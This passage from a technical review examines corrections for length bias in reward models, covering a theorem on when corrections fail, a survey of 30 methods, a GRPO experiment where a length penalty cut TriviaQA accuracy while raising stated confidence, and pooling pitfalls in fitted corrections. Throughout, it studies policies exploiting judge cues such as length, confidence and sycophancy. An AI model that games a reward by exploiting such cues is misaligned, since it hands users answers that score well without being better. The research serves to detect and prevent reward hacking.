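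The definition of substitution includes changes in either direction, so a policy that became less confident would qualify if the true reward did not rise. Suppose length is the judge's only bias and its correlation with confidence is −0.5. Without the correction, the policy's average confidence is 0.5 standard deviations below the starting level. With the correction, both length and confidence are at their starting levels. If the true reward is unchanged, this counts as neutral substitution, even though the final policy exploits neither cue. Also comparing the corrected policy with the starting model would identify such cases.

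Measured averages vary with noise, so a change counts only if it exceeds a margin. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in any single cue that exceeds its margin, and they deliberately do not correct for the number of cues tested. With ten independent cues and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has.

The outcome can also depend on which answers a developer uses to fit the correction. In one simulation, the judge's score fell with length among very short answers and rose with length among the rest. Fitting a straight-line correction to answers of average length removed a length bonus and lowered the true reward, a case of harmful substitution. Fitting it to much shorter answers produced a downward slope, so the correction added a length bonus, and the result was contaminated success. The judge, true reward and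 reference policy were the same in both cases.

### Why fixed test answers cannot tell the outcomes apart

In the central theorem, the judge, the correction, the true reward and the test answers are fixed, and only the reference policy varies. There are four reference policies for which every score calculated on the test answers is the same, yet the correction leads to success with one, contaminated success with another, substitution with a third and overcorrection with the fourth. This covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer.

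The proof is a small extension of the two-cue example. Answers have three features, length, confidence and quality, each with unit variance. The judge's score is the sum of all three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the score. In the test answers, the features are uncorrelated. In the reference policies, length may be correlated with the other two. Removing the length bonus then changes confidence and quality by minus their correlation with length, again divided by β. With β at 1, the four cases look like this:

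| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers contain no information about the reference policy, so we cannot tell from any score on them which row applies. Confidence falls in the proof's substitution case, which makes it an odd example of a policy exploiting a new cue, but this doesn't affect the theorem. Changing the length–confidence correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the rest of the row unchanged.

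The theorem shows that test scores can fail completely, but not how often they mislead in practice. It also assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as they do in most benchmarks. If a developer samples answers from the reference policy and knows β, weighting each answer by exp(r/β) gives an estimate of what the optimized policy will do. This works poorly when optimization moves the policy far from the reference. In the report's opening Gaussian example, average length rose by 2.4 standard deviations, and 10,000 weighted reference answers would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 30 answers sampled from the optimized policy.

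Rankings also don't show changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the order of the answers and the benchmark accuracy stay the same, but the policy behaves as though β had doubled. In the two-cue example, removing the length bonus reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.87 to 0.6. Part of a correction's apparent effect may therefore come from a change in how strongly training optimizes the reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of the scores before and after correction.

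A second theorem shows that the outcome can be identified from the true reward, a list of the surface cues, and answers from the policies trained before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classes depend only on those averages. The hard parts are measuring the true reward and completing the list. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the test can rule out substitution only among the measured cues. They recommend repeating it with two reference policies from different model families.

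### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none had enough of this evidence to establish a clean success.

In five works, the true reward fell in at least one setting, as in R-DPO's results on summaries. For local regression and projection, the falls appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve works, including ODIN, RRM, FiMi-RM and CROME, reported better policies but did not measure enough other cues. The remaining thirteen, such as SimPO and DIR, did not isolate the correction's effect on the true reward of a trained policy. No work in the survey measured the policy's confidence.

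The survey is good evidence that researchers have not looked for substitution, but it can't show how common substitution is. None of the five works with a falling true reward tracked the other cues, so each could simply be a case of overcorrection. The survey's standard is also demanding. Srivastava and colleagues measured both length and refusals for CROME, and found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points under best-of-N, but those two measures were too few to qualify.

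Missing evidence about other cues doesn't cancel the gains these works measured. FiMi-RM's policies wrote shorter answers and had higher length-controlled win rates in all seven reported settings. If confidence also rose, the result would be a contaminated success as defined above, provided the judge's verdicts track real quality. The worry is that the verdicts don't track quality and that the evaluation judge rewards the same cue the policy has started to exploit.

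### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

The direct evidence for substitution comes from an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 with GRPO for 600 steps on general user requests. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with different random seeds at each value. Each group contained four answers of at most 256 tokens, and β was 0.02.

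To measure factual accuracy, they asked the policy 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. They checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. To measure sycophancy, they questioned the policy's correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The last column includes 95% confidence intervals.

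| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. The policy's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy close to their starting values, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues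 classify this as harmful substitution.

Sycophancy did not change significantly, although the Reddit data suggest it should have risen. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model already gave in too often for the rate to rise much, but a starting rate of 0.65 left a fair amount of room. Abandoning a correct answer under questioning is also different from endorsing someone's bad behavior, so the two measures may not move together.

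### Whether a strong penalty explains the result

The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The estimate of the accuracy loss is also imprecise. If the errors at the two penalty strengths are independent and roughly Gaussian, the loss is between 3 and 27 percentage points. Each run was tested on 1,000 questions, so little of that uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The four runs at λ = 8 must therefore have ended with quite different accuracies, and one or two runs with large drops could account for much of the average loss.

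Overconfidence increased mainly because accuracy fell. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy contributing 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence contributing 0.04. It is not obvious how a slight rise in confidence would make a model less accurate on trivia, so both changes may have a single cause.

Excessive pressure to be brief is an obvious possible explanation. Without a penalty, answers had grown by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to correct. A λ of 4 already brought answers back to about their starting length, with no clear rise in confidence or loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect to having only four seeds, which may be right. A λ of 8 pushed answers 22 tokens below the starting length. That penalty wasn't based on an estimate of the reward model's length bonus, whereas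 the correction in the theorems removes exactly the estimated bonus.

The penalty was also extreme relative to β. At λ = 8, it subtracts 0.08 points per token, and dividing by a β of 0.02 gives 4. Unless a higher reward model score offsets this, the optimal policy would make an answer about 55 times (e⁴) less likely for each added token. Training all the way to that optimum would probably produce almost empty answers. These runs stopped far from it, after 600 steps, so the formulas for optimized policies don't describe them well.

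The two-cue model can produce the same pattern without any reward for confidence. Suppose the judge gives no weight to confidence and the penalty leaves a weight of −1 on length. With a correlation of −0.5, length falls by 1 standard deviation and confidence rises by 0.5, because shorter answers contain fewer hedges. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, accuracy falls too. This is still harmful substitution by the definitions above, since another cue changed and the true reward fell. But the developer would need to weaken the penalty, because correcting how the judge scores confidence would have no effect. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence affected the trained policies.

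This explanation fits less well in a milder version, in which a large penalty outweighs the reward model's quality signal and the policy learns only to be brief. Training without a penalty had not improved TriviaQA accuracy, so losing the quality signal should have left accuracy at 0.56, and something else must have made the answers worse.

The unchanged MMLU score rules out some explanations but not all. Choosing a letter requires almost no writing, so a policy that had learned to answer carelessly or give up early could still do well on it. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals on TriviaQA. They consider an increase unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with the correct ones, but such a grader would mark "I don't know" as wrong, so refusals could explain part of the loss.

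The choice of measurements affects the classification too. TriviaQA stood in for the true reward, but the training prompts were general requests, and nobody compared the quality of the policies' answers to such requests. Readers might have preferred the shorter answers. The experiment also measured few other cues. An audit of the same reward model by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found ten features that the model rewarded but a stronger judge disliked, including invented supporting details. The policy may have changed in similar ways that the experiment did not measure.

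Other training runs with length penalties give mixed evidence. Miao and colleagues applied a fixed penalty in PPO to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies refused too readily. The refusals support the idea that pressure shifts to another habit, but Miao and colleagues did not compare them with refusals from a policy trained without the penalty. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* reports milder effects, but its runs used mathematics problems with definite right answers, which leave less for a policy to exploit.

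The form of the penalty may also matter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the rewards in a group instead of subtracting a fixed length penalty, and describes this method as encouraging brevity without weakening the model's ability to solve tasks. If that held for open-ended answers scored by a reward model, the accuracy loss at λ = 8 would seem to come from the crude penalty used there rather than from discouraging length in general.

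Researchers could help separate these explanations by training the same policy on the length penalty alone, with no reward model. If confidence rose and accuracy fell by similar amounts, brevity would be enough to explain the result. If the changes appeared only when the reward model's score was included, that would be much stronger evidence of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues propose a check that takes less compute: testing whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers of the same length. More seeds at λ = 4 would also help, since that penalty restored the original length and is closer to what a careful developer would choose.

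## Whether corrections that pass on fixed test answers hold under optimization

Researchers test most corrections on answers written in advance, whereas training compares new answers that the policy writes for the same prompt. The theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows that a correction can look successful on fixed answers and still produce a worse policy, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Developers of the corrections can reply that many of the policies they trained with them did improve.

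### How pooling prompts can create a bias

A curve fitted to several prompts at once can penalize length by mistake, as the earlier example of coding and factual prompts showed. In the following case, the pooled correlation also makes the faulty correction look perfect. Suppose a reward model has no length bias. Prompt A is a quick factual question with answers of 100 and 200 tokens, both scored 1. Prompt B asks for a detailed plan and has answers of 500 and 600 tokens, both scored 5. The average length is 350 tokens and the average score is 3, so a straight line fitted to all four answers has a slope of

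(250·2 + 150·2 + 150·2 + 250·2) / (250² + 150² + 150² + 250²) = 1,600 / 170,000,

or about 0.0094 points per token. Subtracting that amount for every token changes the scores as follows:

| Answer | Tokens | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shorter | 100 | 1 | 0.06 |
| A, longer | 200 | 1 | −0.88 |
| B, shorter | 500 | 5 | 0.29 |
| B, longer | 600 | 5 | −0.65 |

The correction lowers the correlation between score and length across the four answers from 0.97 to zero. But within each prompt, the two answers used to score the same, and now the longer one scores 0.94 points less. Best-of-N would pick the shorter answer every time, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to write shorter answers.

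The slope comes entirely from the gap between the two prompts' scores, which, as *Poolwise* (2026) points out, has no effect on comparisons within a prompt. Subtracting 4 points from both answers to prompt B would leave the policy's incentives unchanged but make the fitted slope zero. Subtracting 8 points would make the slope −0.0094, and the correction would reward length. The correction therefore differs across three reward models that would train identical policies.

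Subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the line fixes this problem and gives a slope of zero here. The local regression that Huang and colleagues developed for reward models pools answers to different prompts, so it can have the same problem. Their version for prompted judges avoids it because it compares two answers to the same instruction.

### Two corrections under best-of-64

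Lamparth and colleagues looked for this problem in real reward models by re-testing local regression, which subtracts a fitted curve of score against length, and projection, which removes a verbosity direction from the reward model's activations. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then selected the answer that each of the five reward models from *One Bias After Another* scored highest. They fitted both corrections on separate prompts and tested them on 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

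On AlpacaEval, local regression reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length across the pooled prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. Within prompts, however, the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlation for each reward model and a length-controlled win rate for the corrected model's picks against the uncorrected model's picks. A win rate of 50% means no change in quality.

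| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected / projection / local regression | Win rate: projection / local regression |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 / +0.005 / +0.048 | 54.4 / 50.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 / −0.011 / −0.099 | 46.2 / 48.7 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.134 / +0.087 / −0.065 | 51.5 / 50.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | +0.065 / +0.032 / −0.138 | 51.7 / 48.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 / +0.041 / −0.228 | 51.8 / 51.2 |

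After local regression, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt, though three of them had favored longer answers before. Quality fell for two of the five models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for Skywork-Llama. Projection brought every correlation closer to zero and raised the win rate for every model except AllenAI-Llama.

On GSM8K, local regression had the opposite effect on the newer models and gave all four a clear preference for longer solutions:

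| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected / projection / local regression | Problems solved (%): uncorrected / projection / local regression |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 / −0.005 / +0.015 | 32.8 / 36.4 / 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | +0.030 / +0.001 / +0.146 | 71.5 / 71.3 / 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.022 / −0.007 / +0.112 | 68.3 / 68.5 / 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −0.005 / −0.008 / +0.134 | 71.9 / 71.9 / 71.3 |
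| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −0.024 / −0.013 / +0.074 | 65.8 / 65.7 / 66.2 |

This probably happens because harder problems lead to longer solutions with lower scores. The curve across problems then slopes downward, so subtracting it adds a bonus for length within each problem, which is the pooling trap with the opposite sign.

The effects on accuracy are mostly small. Projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. Local regression lowered the average to 61.2%, mainly because AllenAI-Llama's picks were correct on 29 fewer of the 807 problems.

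The comparison favors projection in some ways. The re-test and *One Bias After Another*, which introduced projection, share three authors. For AlpacaEval, the re-test used a verbosity direction built from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, so it reflected within-prompt differences from the start. The re-test used local regression at its standard strength of 1 and didn't tune the strength for each reward model. Tuning might have helped, but no single strength would have suited all five models. A rough interpolation from the AlpacaEval correlations suggests strengths of about 1.4 for DeBERTa, 0.7 for Skywork-Llama and 0.3 for the two Skywork-Qwen models. For AllenAI-Llama, any positive strength would have made the bias worse.

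The win rates are also less certain than the reported significance tests imply. In those tests, 50.4% counts as significantly above 50%, which requires a standard error of about 0.2 points. A simple count of wins over 512 prompts would have a standard error of about 2 points. By that cruder standard, only projection's results for DeBERTa and AllenAI-Llama come close to differing significantly from chance.

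Measuring the correlation with length within prompts, rather than pooling it across them, can expose a faulty correction, but developers still have to measure the quality of the answers. Projection almost eliminated AllenAI-Llama's within-prompt correlation, yet its win rate was the lowest in the table. Skywork-Qwen 0.6B had the largest reversal under local regression, but its win rate rose.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts a trained policy

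Researchers have also looked beyond local regression and projection to study whether reward models that do better on benchmarks train better policies.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) report the most systematic test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn to define the true reward and the other nine as imperfect judges of it. For each judge, they measured accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible gain in true reward that a policy achieved when optimized against that judge. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO. A second measure of rank agreement implies that the more accurate of two judges produced the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO.

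Accuracy is therefore useful, but judges with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. These PPO runs had no KL penalty, and Lamparth and colleagues report that a moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.67. The experiment may also overstate how well benchmarks predict results when a judge has a length bias. Randomly flipped labels make a judge noisier without favoring any one cue, whereas a length bias shifts scores in a consistent direction that the policy can exploit.

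*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when benchmark answers differ substantially from the policy's own. Testing judges on answers from the policy they will train may not solve this problem. When Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's answers with samples from the starting policy, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose only to 0.65 for PPO. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by about 0.05. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a top answer with a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy toward answers that score highly. Pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative for best-of-N.

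*RewardBench 2* (2025) covers more reward models. Across 113 of them, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of answers picked by best-of-16. The researchers also used PPO to train policies on 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. This fits the theorem by Lamparth and colleagues that the same correction can succeed or fail depending on the reference policy.

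Those results matter here because corrections produce small accuracy gains. Local regression raised the average RewardBench score by about 3 points. If a range of almost 19 points on a similar benchmark makes little difference to PPO, a 3-point gain is very weak evidence of a better policy. The correlation of 0.87 adds little support, because it comes from comparing reward models with widely varying scores, while a correction usually changes one model's score by a small amount.

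Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning and have similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in training under both, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

Lamparth and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ivison and colleagues (2024), who trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy with each of four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the weakest policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. This is weak evidence, because the four policies' averages were within 1.2 points of each other, each came from a single run, and the runs with larger reward models used a weaker KL penalty.

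Benchmarks can also miss an improvement. In a 2023 experiment by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, extra training on contrasting instructions changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting PPO policy significantly more useful.

Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much higher correlation with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to ranking errors that would harm training, since some errors are harmless or even helpful. Across three model families, this weighting usually predicted policy performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

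### The case that corrections do hold

Support for the corrections comes from optimization as well as benchmarks. Huang and colleagues trained four policies on rewards corrected by local regression. All four gave shorter answers and had higher length-controlled win rates than policies trained on the uncorrected rewards. If pooled corrections were generally harmful within prompts, this experiment should have shown it, because each DPO pair contained the best and worst of five answers to the same prompt. ODIN, RRM, FiMi-RM and CROME were also tested with trained policies or best-of-N.

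The two sets of results for local regression may differ because the reward models differ. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX and GRM, two of the eight leading reward models in which they had found a severe length bias in 2024. A distorted curve can still help if it removes more bias than it creates. In the re-test, the newer models had much less bias to remove, and local regression brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero on both sets of prompts only for DeBERTa, the one reward model with the old, strong preference for length.

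Huang and colleagues considered their method safe for such models because it reversed few preferences when a reward model's scores were only weakly related to length. However, they measured that relationship across answers pooled from different prompts. In the re-tested models, the pooled correlation averaged 0.316 but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.103, so the method treated the models as more length-biased than they were when comparing answers to the same prompt.

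DPO is also a limited test of whether a correction holds, because the corrected reward never scores new answers during training, so the policy can't learn what else scores well. PPO results are stronger evidence, especially when answers are also checked for correctness. CausalRM passed such a test on mathematics problems. The full length offsets in *Unlocking the Critic* failed one, because accuracy fell when the policy was trained on the continuous score.

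### What a decisive test would include

A developer can begin with best-of-N, which takes little compute because the same sampled answers can be used to test every version of the reward. A correction that lowers quality in this test probably isn't worth a training run. One that does well still needs a run with PPO or GRPO, because best-of-N can pick only from answers that the reference policy already writes. That run needs to continue well past the point where a policy trained on the uncorrected reward starts to exploit it.

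Besides the corrected and uncorrected rewards, the runs should include a plain length penalty, tuned to give the same average length as the correction. This would show whether the more elaborate method improves on a simple penalty. Another run could use the uncorrected reward, rescaled so that its scores vary as much across answers to the same prompt as the corrected scores do. This would separate the effect of removing the bias from the effect of changing the scale.

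Lamparth and colleagues also recommend trying the correction at partial strength if quality falls. In the report's opening Gaussian example, answers average 344 tokens without a correction and 200 with a full one. If quality peaks at 290 tokens, the full correction makes answers worse, but a half-strength correction gives an average of 272 and improves them. In that case, the correction targeted the right feature but was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the correction is removing something that readers value, and changing its strength won't help.

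Developers should have each trained policy answer the same prompts, then compare the answers' length, confidence, sycophancy, formatting and true reward. Lamparth and colleagues advise against estimating the true reward with a judge that follows the same specification as the training reward, because the judge may make the same errors. If none of these measures differs between the corrected and uncorrected policies, the KL divergence between the two policies shows whether the correction affected the policy at all.

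The result must also hold when the setup changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a second reference policy and fitting the correction separately on answers labeled by people and by language models. Several random seeds are also necessary, because their own estimate of lost accuracy was imprecise with four. Comparing the uncorrected reward, the two controls and the correction at half and full strength, with two policies and four seeds each, would take 40 training runs, which is feasible for small models but expensive for large ones.

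## Whether length is a bias or part of quality

Judging a length correction requires some idea of what makes an answer good, and researchers disagree about whether length is part of that. *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, which introduced the product of experts for reward models, treats length as a confounder that interferes with learning what people really want. On this view, a perfect correction would leave no relationship between reward and length.

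The opposing view is that longer answers often win because they contain more of what the reader needed. Even Zhao and colleagues, whose FiMi-RM pushes the correlation between reward and length toward zero, say it is still an open question whether zero is the right target. People often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and some users explicitly ask for detail.

Ordinary preference data fit both views. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were slightly longer on average than rejected ones, but length alone could not separate the two groups.

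### Desirability and amount of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that a judge will accept the answer. It covers things like correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure as conditional entropy. It usually grows with length, but repeating a passage adds nothing to it.

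To test this, they had GPT-4 answer questions under various instructions and then compare those answers with its ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times lost more often than they won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But when the instruction was simply to be detailed or concise, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. This judge apparently rewards extra words only when they add something relevant. GPT-4o's near-zero length bias on Soumik's padded pairs is consistent with this, although the Gemini and Llama judges did prefer padding.

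The experiment doesn't separate the two parts as cleanly as the formula does. Asking for detail without mentioning desirability doesn't hold desirability fixed, so the detailed answers may also have been more accurate or better organized.

Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers with AlpacaEval's ordinary reference answer and with one that GPT-4 had written in the same 200-word length range as the answer under test. The last row comes from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together. All figures are win rates in percent.

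| Answers | People, ordinary reference | GPT-4, ordinary reference | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

GPT-4's unadjusted win rates were within about 5 points of people's, while its length-controlled win rates differed from people's by 7 to 24 points. The adjustment had removed a preference for length that people shared. Length can impress people too, so their agreement doesn't make the preference a good one.

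Matching the length moved each human win rate a little under halfway to 50%. That shift can't all be attributed to bias, because a shorter reference usually also contains less information. The remaining preference still includes length effects, since two answers in the same length range can differ by almost 200 words.

The same caution applies to reward models. Ten of them gave concise answers an average score of 1.2, ordinary answers 3.2 and detailed answers 4.1. Hu and colleagues interpreted this as length bias, but people ranked the answers in the same order, so the order alone isn't evidence of bias. The gaps between the scores could still be too large, which matters because optimization responds to their size.

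Hu and colleagues then checked how much of DPO's benefit came from length. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against ordinary references, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. Most of the gain remained, but DPO had lengthened the answers by only about 80 words, so matching references within a 200-word range may not have removed the full effect of length.

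### Balancing the data, or weighting length by prompt

If length is part of quality, removing its effect on the reward should make policies worse. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found that it did when they used data balancing, which Singhal and colleagues had tried earlier. In balanced preference data, the preferred answer is, say, 50 to 60 tokens longer as often as it is 50 to 60 tokens shorter, so the reward model can't predict the winner from length alone.

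Their own method keeps a length bonus but lets it vary with the question:

r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x) · r_L(x,y).

Here r_Q and r_L are quality and length scores like ODIN's, but the length score stays in the reward. A third head takes only the prompt as input and sets the weight w(x), so a request to explain something complicated in simple terms can get a larger length bonus than a question about why garlic is spicy.

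Bu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on the WebGPT questions. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, which averaged 261 tokens. The table gives the shares of wins and losses, and the rest were ties. The last two columns split the test data by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer in the original pair.

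| Policy | Tokens per answer | All: win / loss | Longer preferred: win / loss | Shorter preferred: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 198 | 0.16 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.48 |
| Balanced data | 125 | 0.25 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.56 | 0.30 / 0.34 |
| ODIN | 206 | 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.22 |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 228 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.26 |

Balancing produced answers much shorter than those from before training, and the policy clearly lost to the uncorrected one. It did worst on questions where people had preferred the longer answer, but it didn't beat the uncorrected policy on the other questions either. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent weight beat the uncorrected policy on both kinds of question, with answers 33 tokens shorter. The paper gives no error bars, so ODIN's narrow overall loss may be a tie.

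The reward models' mistakes help explain these results. The uncorrected model chose wrongly in 64% of the pairs where the shorter answer won and 19% of those where the longer one did. Balancing changed these rates to 37% and 44%, and ODIN to 39% and 45%. The average of the two rates stayed about the same (42% before, 41% and 42% after), so both corrections mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other. The prompt-dependent weight brought the rates to 47% and 30%, for an average of 39%.

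That improvement may not generalize. In four tests on two other datasets and two other base models, the prompt-dependent reward model was always more accurate than the balanced one and ODIN, but it was less accurate than the uncorrected model in three. Bu and colleagues trained policies only in the WebGPT setting, and they note that length exploitation does not appear with every model and dataset.

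The weight also doesn't show whether a preference for length is justified. Bu and colleagues show that their reward model's reliance on length tracked the correlation between length and people's ratings across four forum categories, including baking and legal advice. If people seeking legal advice give higher ratings to longer answers that say nothing more, a weight fitted to those ratings will reward such answers too.

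### Rewarding length when the user asks for it

Length is part of quality when a user asks for "150 words or less". In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six ordinary reward models on conversations and tested them on pairs of answers where only one met a stated word limit. Accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance, so the models' scores depended strongly on length but did not reliably reflect whether an answer met the limit.

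They barely used the prompt. They agreed with the human label in 56% to 64% of test pairs with the real prompts, and in 58% to 65% with the words "empty prompt" in their place. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the label in about 60%.

The obvious remedy is to add word limits to the prompts and train on the resulting preference pairs. Cai and colleagues tried this, and the reward models quickly learned to respect limits but became worse at judging content. Their alternative, response-conditioned training, compares the same answer under two prompts. Suppose the preferred answer to a question about descaling a kettle has 180 words. It should score higher under the original question than under the same question with a limit of 100 words. If the rejected answer has 80 words, it should score higher with that limit than without it. The loss for the two comparisons is

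−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x₁, y_w)) − λ · log σ(r(x₂, y_l) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the original prompt, x₁ adds a limit that the preferred answer y_w breaks, x₂ adds one that the rejected answer y_l meets, and λ weights the second comparison.

Because the answer is the same on both sides, a general bonus for length cancels out, and the reward model can lower this loss only by relating the answer's length to the request. The cancellation also means that the loss doesn't penalize a general bonus, so the ordinary preference pairs still in the training data can teach one. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that a model that detects length explicitly will stop relying on it implicitly. This is plausible, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

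At ICLR 2026, Cai and colleagues reported that their reward model outperformed both ordinary training and corrections such as ODIN across model families and sizes. They also reported that a DPO version had the highest win rates for quality, with shorter answers than the competing methods. The method helps less when a question needs a long answer but doesn't include an explicit request for one, which Bu and colleagues' weight is meant to address.

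### Removing too much, or removing the wrong thing

Overcorrection can mean subtracting too much for a real bias, or subtracting something that was part of quality. Lamparth and colleagues regard length as a mixed case because it contributes directly to comprehensiveness but is also associated with hedging and flattery.

More data won't fix the second kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, in which a classifier that has to ignore a predictive but fragile feature stays less accurate than one that can use it, even with unlimited data.

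The partial-strength test described earlier tells the two apart by looking for a weaker correction that improves true reward. It repeats the optimization with

r_c(x,y) = r(x,y) − c · b · |y|,

where b is the estimated bonus per token and c is a strength between 0 and 1.

Suppose that in the earlier Gaussian example, where uncorrected answers average 344 tokens, an answer loses ((length − best length)/100)² points of quality. The table shows the change in average quality relative to no correction when the best length is 290 tokens, as before, and when it is 380.

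| Strength c | Average tokens | Best length 290 | Best length 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 308 | +0.26 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 272 | +0.26 | −1.04 |
| 0.75 | 236 | 0.00 | −1.94 |
| 1 | 200 | −0.52 | −3.11 |

If the best length is 290 tokens, the developer should weaken the correction, and if it is 380, drop it. But the test is more useful for choosing a correction than for deciding whether length is a bias or part of quality. In the 290 case, the answers improved as they grew from 200 to 290 tokens and got worse only over the last 54, so length was part of quality there too. In this example, the test detects only whether the uncorrected answers have grown past the best length.

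An average over prompts can also mislead. A half-strength correction might improve factual answers but make advice worse, and still raise the overall score. And since true reward is noisy, a developer who tries several strengths will sometimes find one that looks better by luck, so the winning strength needs to be checked in a fresh run.

Few experiments come close to a full test. REFA's penalty worked best at moderate strengths, which is consistent with the strongest penalties having overcorrected. R-DPO's lower win rates on summaries at both strengths suggest that the summaries lost content, unless GPT-4 simply preferred longer ones. Because Bu and colleagues tried balancing at only one strength and measured no other cues, Lamparth and colleagues conclude that its failure could be due to either kind of overcorrection or to harmful substitution.

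### What human ratings would have to show

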